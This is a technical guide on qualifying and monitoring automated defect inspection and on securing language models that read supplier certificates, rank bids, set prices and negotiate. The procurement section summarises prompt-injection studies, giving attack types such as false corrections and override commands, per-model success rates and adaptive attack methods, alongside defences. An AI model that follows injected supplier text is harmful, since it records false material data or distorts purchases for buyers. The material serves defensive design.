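Twenty-nine pictures of one cracked bracket don't count as 29 tests. The Department of Defense compares repeated inspections to having five people look at the same apple to estimate the share of red apples in a barrel. If all five agree that the apple is red, they know no more about the rest of the barrel than one person would. Repeated pictures of a crack show how consistent the system is, but each new crack adds information about the cracks the system will have to inspect.

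### Testing for defects that someone chooses

The formula covers only defects like those in the sample. Suppose 1% of cracks start under a lug that hides them from the camera. A random sample of 29 cracks has a 75% chance of containing none of these, and even a larger sample might contain only one or two. The average risk would still be low, but someone who knew about the lug could deliver brackets cracked only there, and the system would miss every one.

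The plant therefore needs two further tests. In the first, quality staff collect hard cases, such as cracks at the edge of the picture, cracks on dull metal and rare defects from old customer complaints. They can also repeat the test at the brightest and dimmest lighting the line allows.

The second is a red-team test, in which authorized testers try to get parts they know are defective through inspection. Each attempt should start with the access a real attacker would have. One tester could play the supplier and change only the part, and another could play a maintenance contractor with access to the camera connection. Since altered pictures will probably fool the model, the contractor's test should focus on whether another control catches the attempt. The team should use an isolated copy of the line, or count every test part in and out, so that none reaches a customer.

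The plant should report the three results separately, as in this invented example.

| Test | Result | What the plant can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 299 cracked brackets, taken at random from production | None missed | At least 99% detection of cracks like these, at 95% confidence |
| 40 hard cases | 6 missed, 5 of them at the edge of the picture | The camera's view is too narrow |
| 12 red-team attempts | 3 succeeded, all by swapping parts after inspection | The area between the camera and packing needs a barrier |

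A combined detection rate of 97.4% (nine misses in 351) would be meaningless, because it depends on how many hard cases and red-team attempts the staff happened to include. The red team's success rate of three in 12 doesn't predict a real attacker's chance of success either, since a real attacker would choose the method most likely to work. The plant should fix each weakness, repeat the attempt that exposed it and keep that attempt for future tests. If developers use the hard cases for retraining, staff need new ones for the next blind trial.

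### Sending known defects down the line

Once the system is in production, seeded defects are the quickest way to find out that it has stopped working. The Department of Defense recommends regular checks, for example daily or weekly, with known defects other than those used to calibrate the equipment. It also warns against letting the inspectors or the system come to recognize the test pieces. Operators should know that checks happen, but not when or with which parts.

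If the brake-part maker sends one cracked bracket through every hour, a complete failure will show up within the hour. If detection falls to 50%, there is a 97% chance that the system will miss at least one of five test brackets. A fall from 98% to 90% is much harder to notice. The maker would need to send 29 brackets, over nearly two days, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one miss, and a healthy system would miss one about every three days anyway.

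The plant can deal with this by using two kinds of seeded defect. The first is a crack so large that a working system almost never misses it, so a single miss justifies stopping the line. The second is a crack near the smallest dangerous size, and staff should plot the system's scores for these cracks over time. If a bracket that used to score 70 now scores 50 against a rejection threshold of 40, the system still rejects it but has probably become less sensitive.

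If the system misses a seeded defective part, such as a cracked bracket, that part could reach a customer. A separate reader before packing should check every serial number against a list of seeded parts and divert any match. The inspection computer shouldn't have access to that list, because anyone who controlled the computer could use it to treat the seeded parts differently. Seeded parts also collect scratches and dirt, so staff should examine them regularly and replace them.

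### Re-inspecting a sample of passed parts

To catch defects that nobody thought to seed, the plant takes a backstop sample, a random share of passed parts that it inspects again by an independent method. Using the same model to check a second photograph wouldn't count as independent. For cracked iron brackets, the method could be magnetic particle testing, in which fine magnetic particles gather at cracks in magnetised metal.

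The chance of finding at least one escape is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share re-inspected × detection rate)ᵏ

Here k is the number of escapes among the passed parts. If the plant re-inspects 2% and the second method finds 90% of defects, each escape has a 1.8% chance of being found. With 50 escapes, the chance of finding at least one is about 60%, and with 150 it is about 93%. If the second method found 70% of defects, these chances would fall only to about 51% and 88%.

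The sample is therefore useful for detecting a failing inspection model but not for catching individual defective parts, since it misses more than 98% of escapes. If the brake-part maker's camera system stopped catching cracks altogether, about 48 cracked brackets would pass each day. Re-inspecting 2%, or 192 brackets a day, would have a 58% chance of revealing the failure on the first day and a 93% chance within three days. For a 95% chance on the first day, the plant would have to re-inspect nearly 7%, or about 640 brackets.

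A clean record also becomes informative over time, though one clean day shows almost nothing. If a month's sample of 3,840 brackets contains no cracks, the plant can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.09% of passed brackets are cracked. If 0.5% of brackets are still cracked before inspection, the system must be catching at least about 83% of the cracked ones.

Software outside the inspection system should choose which passed parts to recheck, and only after each part has passed, so that nobody altering a picture can know whether that part will be checked. The plant can add parts that scored just below the defect threshold, where ordinary errors are most likely, but it should count them separately. An attacker may give a cracked part a very low score, so the random sample must still cover the whole range of passing scores.

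### Alarms for pictures and scores

Seeded defects and backstop samples cover only a few parts, but software can check every picture. It can measure brightness, sharpness and the part's position, and send any part with an unusual picture to a person. This catches a dirty lens or a moved lamp, but not a faint alteration or an old picture of a good part substituted for the current one.

The reject rate is another signal. ENIQ expects unfamiliar data to show up first as more false rejects, because far more good parts than defective ones pass under the camera. But the spot-weld model described earlier would probably have passed more defects if its images had been dimmer, so a plant should also set an alarm for too few rejects.

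At the original threshold, the brake line should reject about 15 brackets an hour, and the number would almost always fall between 4 and 26 by chance. The looser threshold would reject about six an hour, which might not trigger an hourly alarm. Over an eight-hour shift, however, it would reject about 46 instead of the usual 119, far below the normal range of about 87 to 151. The plant should therefore monitor both hourly and shift totals. These ranges assume that defects arrive independently, but real defects often come in batches, so the plant should adjust the limits to its own records.

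A change in the typical score of passed parts can give an even earlier warning. Staff should compare the typical score with the scores from the qualification test, not with last week's, because a baseline that moves every week would hide slow drift. If an alarm goes off, they should look for the cause before changing the threshold. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for ships, also calls for continuous monitoring.

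Measurement-system analysis shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the inspection rather than from differences between parts. ASTM and the car industry both have guides to it. For example, staff could send 30 brackets past each of two cameras three times, in random order and on different shifts. They have to take new photographs each time because a frozen model normally gives the same picture the same score. If one bracket scores 38, 41 and 39 against a threshold of 40, whether it passes depends on chance, and a person should examine brackets in that range. The analysis measures consistency but not accuracy, so a system that passed the same cracked bracket all six times would still look consistent.

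### People who check the machine's work

Having a person re-examine every reject reduces waste, but it can't catch defective parts that the model passed, because the person never sees them. It can also let more defective parts through. In the first example, 49 of the 248 rejects are cracked. If the inspector wrongly releases 10% of these, about five more cracked brackets reach the customer, raising the total from one to about six. The detection rate for cracks falls from 98% with the model alone to about 88% with the model and inspector together. A second person should confirm any release, ideally with a different test.

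Plants have no standard miss rate to use for their own inspectors. ENIQ notes that even highly experienced and qualified inspectors vary in performance, but gives no figure. The Department of Defense considers the inspector the most important source of variation in many inspections, so it wants several inspectors chosen at random for a qualification test, not just the best one. Alzarooni and colleagues point out that inspectors also differ in how much risk they accept, so two people may see the same mark and reach different verdicts.

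People may also rely too much on the machine. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, summarise research which found that people tend to shift responsibility for decisions onto machines and can overlook cases that need their own judgement. It also found that people often lose trust in a machine after it makes errors. On the brake line, an inspector might accept the machine's passes without looking closely and, after seeing hundreds of false rejects, might also start to release parts it had correctly rejected.

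ENIQ warns that a model's results can influence a human inspector even when the two are supposed to inspect independently, so it concludes that the model needs qualification however the plant uses it. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* leaves qualified people responsible for the outcome, but they can exercise that responsibility only if they can reach their own view. Inspectors of the backstop sample therefore shouldn't see the model's score until they have recorded a verdict.

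The plant should also measure its inspectors with seeded defects. Someone who checks 192 passed brackets a day would find a crack about once in two months, even if they missed none, and could stop expecting one. Adding two or three known cracked brackets a day would keep inspectors expecting cracks and show how many they miss. If the miss rate rises towards the end of a shift, shorter turns may help more than further training.

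### What to do when a check fails

A failed check puts in doubt every part inspected since the last successful one. At 600 parts an hour, that is 4,800 parts if checks are eight hours apart and 600 if they are hourly. If the model missed every crack during that time, about 24 cracked parts would have passed in eight hours, or three in one hour. An hourly check takes up only one in every 600 places on the line.

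The plant should decide in advance who can stop the line, and then follow these steps in order:

1. **Stop** automatic release. Production can continue only if there is room to hold the parts or another way to inspect them.
2. **Quarantine** every part since the last successful check, including those already packed. Before anyone changes the system, staff should copy the model, settings, pictures and logs, because restoring an old version could destroy the evidence.
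3. **Re-inspect** the parts independently, by a method that doesn't use the suspect camera or model.
4. **Trace** any parts that have left the plant, using serial numbers and shipping records, and warn the customers who have them. Legal duties may set deadlines for this.
5. **Restore** the last known good version, and test it with the locked reference pictures and fresh seeded defects before the line restarts.

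Tracing shouldn't wait until re-inspection is complete, because a customer may have fitted the brackets by then. At one minute per part, a single inspector would need 80 hours to check 4,800 parts, but only ten to check 600. Re-inspection with a 90% detection rate would still miss two or three of the 24 cracked brackets. For a safety-critical part, the plant may have to use a second method or scrap the whole batch.

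The search starts from the last successful check, but the problem may have begun earlier, because a system that has lost half its sensitivity will still catch some seeded defects, and someone may have altered only selected pictures. If re-inspection finds cracked brackets near the beginning of the quarantined period, staff should extend the quarantine to earlier parts until they reach a long run with no missed defects. Restoring the model won't fix a problem caused by a lamp or a lens, so the final test has to use real parts as well as stored pictures.

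The plant can avoid most recalls of this kind by holding finished parts until the next check succeeds. With hourly checks, the brake-part maker would need space for about 600 brackets, and the next check would reveal a sudden complete failure before any affected brackets left the building.

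## Supplier documents and bids read by language models

Even a well-qualified camera system can't show how strong the iron in a brake bracket is. The brake-part maker depends on the foundry's material certificate for that, and the language model that reads the certificate had the highest score in the maker's ranking. Text that a supplier adds to a certificate or quotation can change what the model records, and in tests false corrections did this more often than open commands. Newer models resist commands much better, but no model can detect a false strength value from a neatly printed page alone, so the most important controls lie outside the model.

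### From the foundry's file to the purchasing record

Language models can save a buyer a lot of money. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe a car maker that used an LLM to read thousands of supplier contracts and found millions of dollars in agreed price reductions that its buyers had not followed up. The same kind of model can read a foundry's quotation before the contract is signed and the certificate that comes with each delivery. Both documents go through roughly these steps.

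| Step | What happens | How the supplier can influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Software files the document under a supplier and an order | The sender chooses the file, the sender's name and the reference numbers |
| Text extraction | Software turns the PDF or scan into plain text | The file can contain text that a person doesn't see on the page |
| Reading | The model receives that text together with the buyer's request | The model may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction or correction |
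| Record | The model fills in fields such as batch number and strength, often with a free-text note | A false figure enters a field, or the supplier's wording enters the note |
| Comparison | Ordinary code compares the strength with the specification | The code relies on whatever figure is in the field |
| Ranking | A model or a formula compares the quotations | Wording, claims and the order of the bids can shift the ranking |
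| Order and payment | A buyer or an agent acts on the record | An agent that reads the note or the original file can be misled again |

The plant can keep out most hidden text by turning each page into an image and reading text only from the image. This reduces accuracy somewhat on poor scans, and tiny or pale print may still get through.

The free-text note is easier to overlook. If it contains the sentence "revised payment terms confirmed", a person or program reading it later cannot tell from the note alone that the claim came from the supplier.

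### What happened when researchers added text

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) of Purdue University tested this on industrial paperwork. They had five LLMs turn source documents into records for six tasks, and added text either to the source document or at the end of the prompt. The added text was of five kinds: commands to ignore part of the original request, requests to leave something out, false corrections, demands for a different format, and attempts to extract confidential information. These attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

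| Task | What the model produced | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Product data | A standard digital record from a datasheet | 70.4% |
| Quality control | An inspection report from an inspector's notes | 70.4% |
| Chemical safety | A hazard summary from a supplier's safety sheet | 64.0% |
| Maintenance | A work order from sensor logs and technicians' notes | 64.0% |
| Procurement | A compliance record from a supplier's quotation | 62.8% |
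| Customs | A goods code and restricted-substance flags | 59.0% |

Attacks succeeded in 57.0% of trials when the attack text was in the source document and in 73.2% when it was at the end of the prompt. A dishonest foundry controls only its own documents, so the 57.0% figure is the relevant one for that threat. The 73.2% figure fits an insider or someone who has broken into the software that assembles the prompt.

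False corrections were the most successful kind of text in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. Commands to override the request succeeded least often, in 47.7% of trials. The success rate of requests to leave something out varied most, from 27% in maintenance to 78% in quality control. The quality control figure is a concern because an inspection report that omits a defect looks just like a report on a good part. The plant can reduce the risk by using ordinary code to require an entry for every item on the inspector's list, even if the entry is "none found".

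Success rates varied even more between models than between tasks. Attacks succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials on three small, freely downloadable models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), in 55.8% on GPT-4o and in 10.7% on a version of Claude Sonnet. Override commands never worked on Claude. False corrections worked in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45% of trials on Claude, where they made up about 85% of successful attacks.

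A language model's warning can itself expose confidential information. In one procurement trial, Claude flagged an embedded instruction to cut the price to one cent and kept the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place but repeated the number in the warning. A plant should therefore send such warnings to a restricted log rather than the shared purchasing record.

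The study is good evidence that the attack works on this kind of task, but weak evidence of how often it would work at a particular plant. The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of models. GPT-4o and Claude alone would have averaged about 33%. The researchers used synthetic documents and counted successes with software that searched the outputs for marker text. A warning that repeated the marker could therefore count as a success, and nobody checked whether the rest of the record was correct.

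The paper also contains inconsistencies. It lists "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" among its models but reports results for "Claude Sonnet 5", so it is unclear which version the 45% belongs to. The design it describes, with three variants of each kind of text, would have produced 4,500 trials, but the paper reports 3,000.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

Newer models stop most known attacks, but they do worse against an attacker who can keep trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks collected in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team then had a group of cooperating AI agents search for new attacks in 100 invented scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. An attack counted as successful if it made the model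 carry out an action unrelated to its task. The table shows the results against the strongest attacker.

| Model under attack | Scenarios that withstood 150 attempts | Scenarios that withstood all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Anyone can download the last three models, which makes them attractive to a plant that wants to keep supplier data on its own computers. Their results suggest that such a plant should rely very little on the model's own resistance. The Gemini models might do better in normal use, because the researchers switched off the separate filters normally used with them. The unrelated actions were also mostly harmless, and models might block obviously damaging ones more often.

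The attacker's strength also mattered. When the attacking agents ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in at least 99% of scenarios. A model that passes a security test this year may therefore do worse next year, even if it hasn't changed, because attackers have better tools.

A foundry usually sends one quotation and learns weeks later whether it won, so it rarely gets 320 attempts with feedback. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 tasks. The first attempt succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases, and 15 attempts raised this to between 7.9% and 16.8%, depending on the model. In a separate test with the same number of attempts, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 cases when they could see earlier replies and in none when they couldn't.

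Two of the tasks resemble purchasing. In one, the attacker tried to raise a supplier's score by writing an answer in its security questionnaire. This worked in 7 of 15 cases on Gemini and never on the other two models. In the other, the attacker used a doctored invoice to try to trigger a restocking order for more than 10,000 items. This failed in all 45 cases.

These first-attempt rates are far below the 45% that Watson's team measured on Claude, probably because the tasks differ. Most of Jain's attackers had to get a result that the model had been told or trained to avoid, while a false correction only has to change a fact, which looks like ordinary work.

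Buyers can make it harder for suppliers to practise manipulating the model by withholding its detailed output and checking for repeated submissions of the same document. Withholding the output also gives honest suppliers less help with a rejected certificate. A determined supplier could still practise privately on the same model, so buyers shouldn't reveal which one they use.

A later release isn't always safer either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.4 (12.6%) than on the smaller and older GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 also succeeded 8.4% of the time, but under attack it completed only 52.6% of its assigned tasks, compared with 75.0% normally. A certificate reader that behaved like this would delay deliveries even when the attacks failed.

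### Why a false correction is harder to stop than a command

Developers can train models to ignore sentences that order the reader to approve a batch, and a filter can search for them, because such sentences have no place in a material certificate. A false correction to a strength value is harder to detect, because foundries do reissue certificates, fix typing errors and replace a result after a second test. If a document gives two strengths, the later one is often right, and a dishonest correction can be worded exactly like an honest one.

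Separating instructions from data doesn't solve this. Even if the software marks the whole certificate as data, the false figure is part of that data, and the model is designed to copy it. Watson and her co-authors give a similar explanation and recommend checking several sources against one another.

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of shopping agents, also found that attacks work better when they resemble the agent's task. The researchers tested two agent programs on a test shopping site, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 1,872 of the 3,168 runs, the misleading text was in content that a reviewer or seller could write. These attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the program and model.

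The researchers then varied the text's purpose. When it promoted a product of the kind the user wanted, it succeeded in 71% of runs on one program and 79% on the other. When it promoted a different kind of product, the rates were 31% and 28%. When its purpose was something other than a purchase, they were 6% and 28%. A false strength figure in a document meant to report strength most resembles the first case, because it is very close to the program's task.

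Telling a model to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it can help somewhat. When Jain and colleagues added this instruction, it cut the attackers' success rate across six tasks from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two tasks with forged claims of authority, successes fell to zero. In the supplier questionnaire, they fell from 6 of 45 to 1 of 45, which could be chance.

For certificates, that instruction would also make the model ignore genuine corrections, and a supplier could get around it by putting the false figure first. It is safer to have the model report every strength it finds and have ordinary code hold the batch if there is more than one.

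None of this helps against a cleanly forged certificate, the kind AOG Technics used, because the model correctly records what is printed, so the forger doesn't need prompt injection. Injection is more useful to a supplier who can't change the main figure unnoticed, for example because a clerk compares the printed page with a copy from the test house.

### When a model ranks the bids

A supplier can gain an advantage without stating anything false or giving the model a command, because models react to how a bid looks and where it appears. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

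In the study's statistical model, each feature adds an amount β to a product's appeal, which multiplies the odds of choosing it over another product by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, β for the top row was 1.224, so being there multiplied the odds by about 3.4. The factor was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given two identical products, one in the top row and the other directly below it, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the upper one about 77% of the time.

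Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. The position bias also remained when the models received a plain data list instead of a picture of the page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Buyers should therefore retest a ranking tool after every model update.

The wording of product descriptions also affected what the shopping models bought. The researchers had an AI agent rewrite descriptions to appeal to the models. One round of rewriting significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points. Pictures can have a larger effect. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, adding false promotional claims to one product's image raised its share of choices from 10% to 77%.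 The share was still 23% when a low customer rating appeared beside the image.

Suppliers may also gain an advantage by replying first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites the Magentic Marketplace study, in which agents tended to take the first proposal, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. Buyers would remove this advantage by holding all quotations until the deadline and releasing them together, but the purchase would take longer.

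These were mostly consumer products such as toothpaste and fitness watches, and a buyer of castings would give a model much more detailed requirements. The simplest precaution still applies, which is to let the model extract the figures and have a formula do the ranking. If a foundry doesn't replace rejected castings free of charge, for example, the brake-part maker could compare quotations by this cost:

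cost per good casting = quoted price ÷ (1 − share rejected in the past)

A €4.00 casting with 5% rejects costs €4.21 by this measure, and a €4.10 casting with 1% rejects costs €4.14. The second foundry wins no matter how the first describes itself, because the reject rates come from the buyer's own records. A new supplier has no such record, so a person has to judge it. A buyer who wants a model to judge qualities that don't fit a formula can run the comparison several times, with the bids in a new random order each time, and distrust any ranking that changes.

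### Agents that set prices and negotiate

Pricing agents show the same weakness. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated two competing firms that used LLMs to set prices over 300 rounds. They changed only the market information given to one firm's model, for example by adding a gloomy remark about demand. The remark contained no instructions or numbers, and actual demand never changed.

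They measured the result with an index based on the average profit of both firms:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint maximum profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the firms made the same profit as under ordinary competition, 1 means they made as much as they could by setting prices together, and a negative figure means they made less profit than under ordinary competition.

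| Model | No remark | Gloomy remark | Remark, with text removal | Remark, with price limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |

Removing the remark before it reached the model worked much better than limiting the price afterwards. The limits kept the price at or above cost, within a fixed range and within 15% of the previous price, but a price barely above cost meets all these conditions and still earns almost nothing. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was worse with the limits than without them.

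A real competitor might hesitate to try this because the index covers both firms, so the attacker can lose too. In the two-firm tests on downloadable models, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as far as the target's. Removing all commentary could discard a supplier's true warning about a shortage, so the buyer can instead keep such remarks away from the pricing agent and send them to a person.

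Negotiating agents can make bad deals without any attack. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The middle group did so in 0.6% of cases, and the strongest group never did.

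Ordinary code can catch contracts that would lose money by calculating the profit before anyone signs, provided that the costs come from the company's own books and not from the conversation. This check takes little work, but it won't detect a profitable contract that gives most of the gain to the other side.

How the agents divided the gain depended mainly on how patient their prompts told them to be. These settings explained 90% of the variation that the experiment produced. Someone who can edit one line of a prompt could therefore give away much of the company's margin without changing the model, so the prompt needs the same protection as an inspection threshold. The vendor also mattered. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A company should rerun its test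 negotiations before it changes vendors.

### Limiting what a misleading document can do

The model that reads supplier documents should not be able to send e-mails, place orders or change supplier records. Software should remove hidden text before the model reads a file and mark clearly where the supplier's text begins and ends. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for grant applications, where the applicant also writes the document that the model judges. The system cleans each application first and records any attempted prompt injection. Cleaning can damage tables and symbols, so a clerk will have to read some certificates.

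The model should then fill in fixed fields, such as a batch number, a strength and a unit, and only those fields should go to the next program. Ordinary code has to enforce this. Watson's team used a format that prohibited extra fields, but attacks on the format still succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials. If a program had rejected every record that broke the rules, many of these attacks would only have caused a delay.

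A second model from a different vendor could read the same file, and code could hold the batch if the two records differ. In tests by Jain and colleagues, text that had fooled one model fooled another in only 12% of replays. But text that had fooled GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, so the protection depends on which models are paired. A second reader also doubles the running cost, and it can't expose a forged document that simply states a false figure, because both models would record the same figure.

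The system also needs a way to record that a requirement hasn't been confirmed. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report on an Alibaba model for industrial purchasing, describes a scheme in which each requirement is marked satisfied, violated or unknown. A missing value, an unverified supplier claim or an out-of-date certificate counts as unknown, and a product with any unknown requirement isn't eligible. Alibaba presents this as a design and hasn't tested it from end to end. If 50 batches arrive each week, 10% of them are marked unknown and each takes a clerk 15 minutes to resolve, the scheme adds about an hour and a quarter of work a week, plus the delay to production.

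Someone has to confirm the certificate with the organisation that issued it before "unknown" can become "satisfied". The contact details must come from the buyer's own records, because a forger can print a false telephone number on the certificate. The clerk should give the batch number and ask for the strength without mentioning the certificate's figure, so that the issuer has to look it up. The check may take a few minutes of work and a day of waiting. A plant that can't do it for every batch should start with new suppliers and safety-critical parts. If the foundry tested its own metal, the call only confirms what the foundry wrote, so the plant needs an independent strength test.

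Supplier approval, ordering and payment should remain separate when software does the work. One AI agent may propose a new supplier, a second may order from approved suppliers, and a third may pay once the order, delivery and invoice match. Changes to bank details should be confirmed by calling a number already on file. The separation is lost if all three agents share a login or read the same supplier notes. SecureWorld's *When Procurement Gets an AI Assist, Security Gets a New Attack Surface* (2026) cites a survey of security chiefs in which 21% of organisations still relied on shared logins or accounts with broad permissions to control AI agents' access. Separate accounts take more administration and slow urgent purchases.

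Finally, the purchasing system should cap how much an agent can spend. Suppose the brake-part maker sets hard limits of €5,000 per order and €20,000 per supplier per month. One dishonest supplier could then obtain at most €20,000 in wrongful orders a month, however badly it misled the agent. The order limit alone would allow any number of smaller orders, as in the unverified $5 million story. With 30 approved suppliers, the total could still reach €600,000 a month, so the maker also needs a monthly limit on the agent's total spending. Purchases above any of these limits then have to wait for a person, who should read the original quotation as well as the model's summary.

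### A certificate for 450 megapascals

Suppose the specification for the iron in the brackets requires a tensile strength of at least 420 megapascals. A batch arrives with a certificate, apparently from an outside test house, that gives 450. The model reads the figure correctly, the code finds that it meets the requirement, and the software releases the batch. If the system treated figures from unconfirmed certificates as unknown, it would hold the batch. A clerk would then ask the test house for its result and learn that it was 390.

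The iron is therefore 30 megapascals too weak, and the certificate overstates its strength by 60. The mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because someone may have mistyped the figure or attached the certificate for another batch. The maker should keep the castings on hold, save the original file, ask the foundry for an explanation and have a different laboratory test a sample. If that test also gives about 390, the maker should reject the batch and check earlier certificates from the same foundry. A figure of 430 from the test house would have met the specification, but the mismatch with the certificate would still need an explanation.

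The controls that would reveal the problem depend on where the false figure came from.

| How 450 reached the record | Two strengths in the file | Call to the test house | Independent strength test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier added a false correction to a genuine certificate for 390 | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The supplier forged a clean certificate | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
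| The test house itself recorded a false result | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it |

The third row resembles the SAPA and Kobe Steel cases, in which the metal's producers falsified their own results. Only a test of the metal covers all three rows, but it is the slowest and most expensive control. The hardness check suggested earlier is cheaper and would expose very weak iron, but the 7% shortfall here may be too small for such a rough test to detect.

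A pulling test is more precise, though its results vary too. If their standard deviation is 10 megapascals, iron with a true strength of 390 would reach 420 in only about one test in 740. Iron with a true strength of 415 would pass about 31% of single tests. Averaging four samples would cut that 31% to about 16%, at four times the cost.

The maker could test one batch in ten, chosen at random after delivery. A foundry that delivered weak iron every time would then have a 90% chance of being caught within 22 batches. If only one batch in 20 were weak, a 90% chance would take about 460 batches. Random tests are therefore a reasonable defence against constant cheating but a poor one against occasional cheating. To catch occasional cheating, the maker would do better to confirm every certificate for a safety-critical part and to test every batch for which the foundry did its own testing.

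## Keeping forecasts and automatic ordering stable

Forecasts and ordering rules determine how many castings a plant buys. They can turn a small false record into a much larger order, which grows again at each supplier further up the chain. Language models that place orders can also cause large swings in order size without any false records, even when customers buy the same amount every week. Order limits reduce the damage, but a limit tight enough to stop most false orders will also block some real ones. Companies therefore need to check their demand records against evidence that is harder to fake.

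### How a false record grows into a large order

The common ordering rule described earlier brings total stock, including goods already on order, up to a target each week. If delivery takes L weeks and the forecast is the average of the last p weeks, the rule comes to:

order = (1 + L/p) × last week's demand − (L/p) × demand p weeks earlier

The order has to replace last week's sales and raise stock to the new target. One week's figure has a weight of 1/p in the average, and the target multiplies that average by L. After another p weeks the figure drops out of the average, and the target falls back.

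In the pump example, suppose the distributor normally sells 1,000 pumps a week, delivery takes four weeks, and the software averages sales over five weeks. Someone then enters a false sale of 100 pumps. The average rises by 20 and the target by 80, so the software orders 180 extra pumps, 100 to replace those supposedly sold and 80 to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the false sale drops out of the average and the software orders 80 fewer pumps than usual. The other 100 stay in the warehouse as surplus until a stock count reveals them.

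The pump maker receives an order for 1,180 pumps and has no reason to doubt it. If it uses the same rule, it orders 1.8 × 180 = 324 extra castings, and the foundry orders metal for about 583 extra. Five weeks after that increase, the foundry orders metal for 778 fewer castings than normal. A false record worth 10% of one week's sales has caused the foundry's orders to swing from 58% above normal to 78% below.

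Executives at Procter & Gamble named this growth the bullwhip effect, as Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect*. Families bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders varied a good deal and wholesalers' orders varied even more. Chen's team measure the effect by dividing the variance of a company's orders by the variance of the demand it receives. If demand in one week doesn't depend on demand in earlier weeks, this ratio is at least:

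1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 4 and p = 5 the ratio is 3.88, so the typical swing in the distributor's orders is about twice the swing in its sales. The ratio can be higher if the software also recalculates the safety stock from recent forecast errors. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five would lower the ratio to 1.48, and the false sale would add 120 pumps to the next order instead of 180, but the forecast would take 20 weeks to catch up fully with a real change in demand.

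Real supply chains are more complicated. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of the field, notes that longer delivery times don't always increase the bullwhip effect, and that forecasting the delivery time can itself cause it. The second point matters for security because false delivery records, such as false shipment positions, could distort the forecast. If they raised the distributor's estimated delivery time from four weeks to five, the target would rise by 1,000 pumps at once, more than five times the effect of the false sale.

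Swings can also start without any false record in the company's own systems. Chen's team list batch ordering, price promotions and expected shortages among the causes. Suppliers often ration a scarce product by order size, so customers order more than they need. Someone who spread a false rumour of a shortage could therefore trigger inflated orders, all from real customers.

### What sharing customer demand changes

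The pump maker overreacts partly because it treats the distributor's orders as demand. If the distributor also sent its sales figures, the pump maker and the foundry could forecast from those instead. They would still have to fill the orders they received, so some amplification would remain. The table shows the effect of the false sale of 100 pumps with and without shared sales figures, assuming each business orders as soon as it receives an order.

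| | First jump, sales not shared | Five weeks later | Variance ratio | First jump, sales shared | Five weeks later | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | +180 | −80 | 3.9 | +180 | −80 | 3.9 |
| Pump maker | +324 | −288 | 19.2 | +260 | −160 | 9.3 |
| Foundry | +583 | −778 | 106.7 | +340 | −240 | 17.3 |

The variance ratios compare each business's orders with real customer demand. When businesses don't share customer demand, the ratios grow faster than they would if each stage multiplied them by 3.88. This is because the distributor's orders tend to rise and then fall five weeks later, and the pump maker's five-week average exaggerates that pattern. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) likewise conclude in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* that sharing customer demand reduces the effect but can't remove it.

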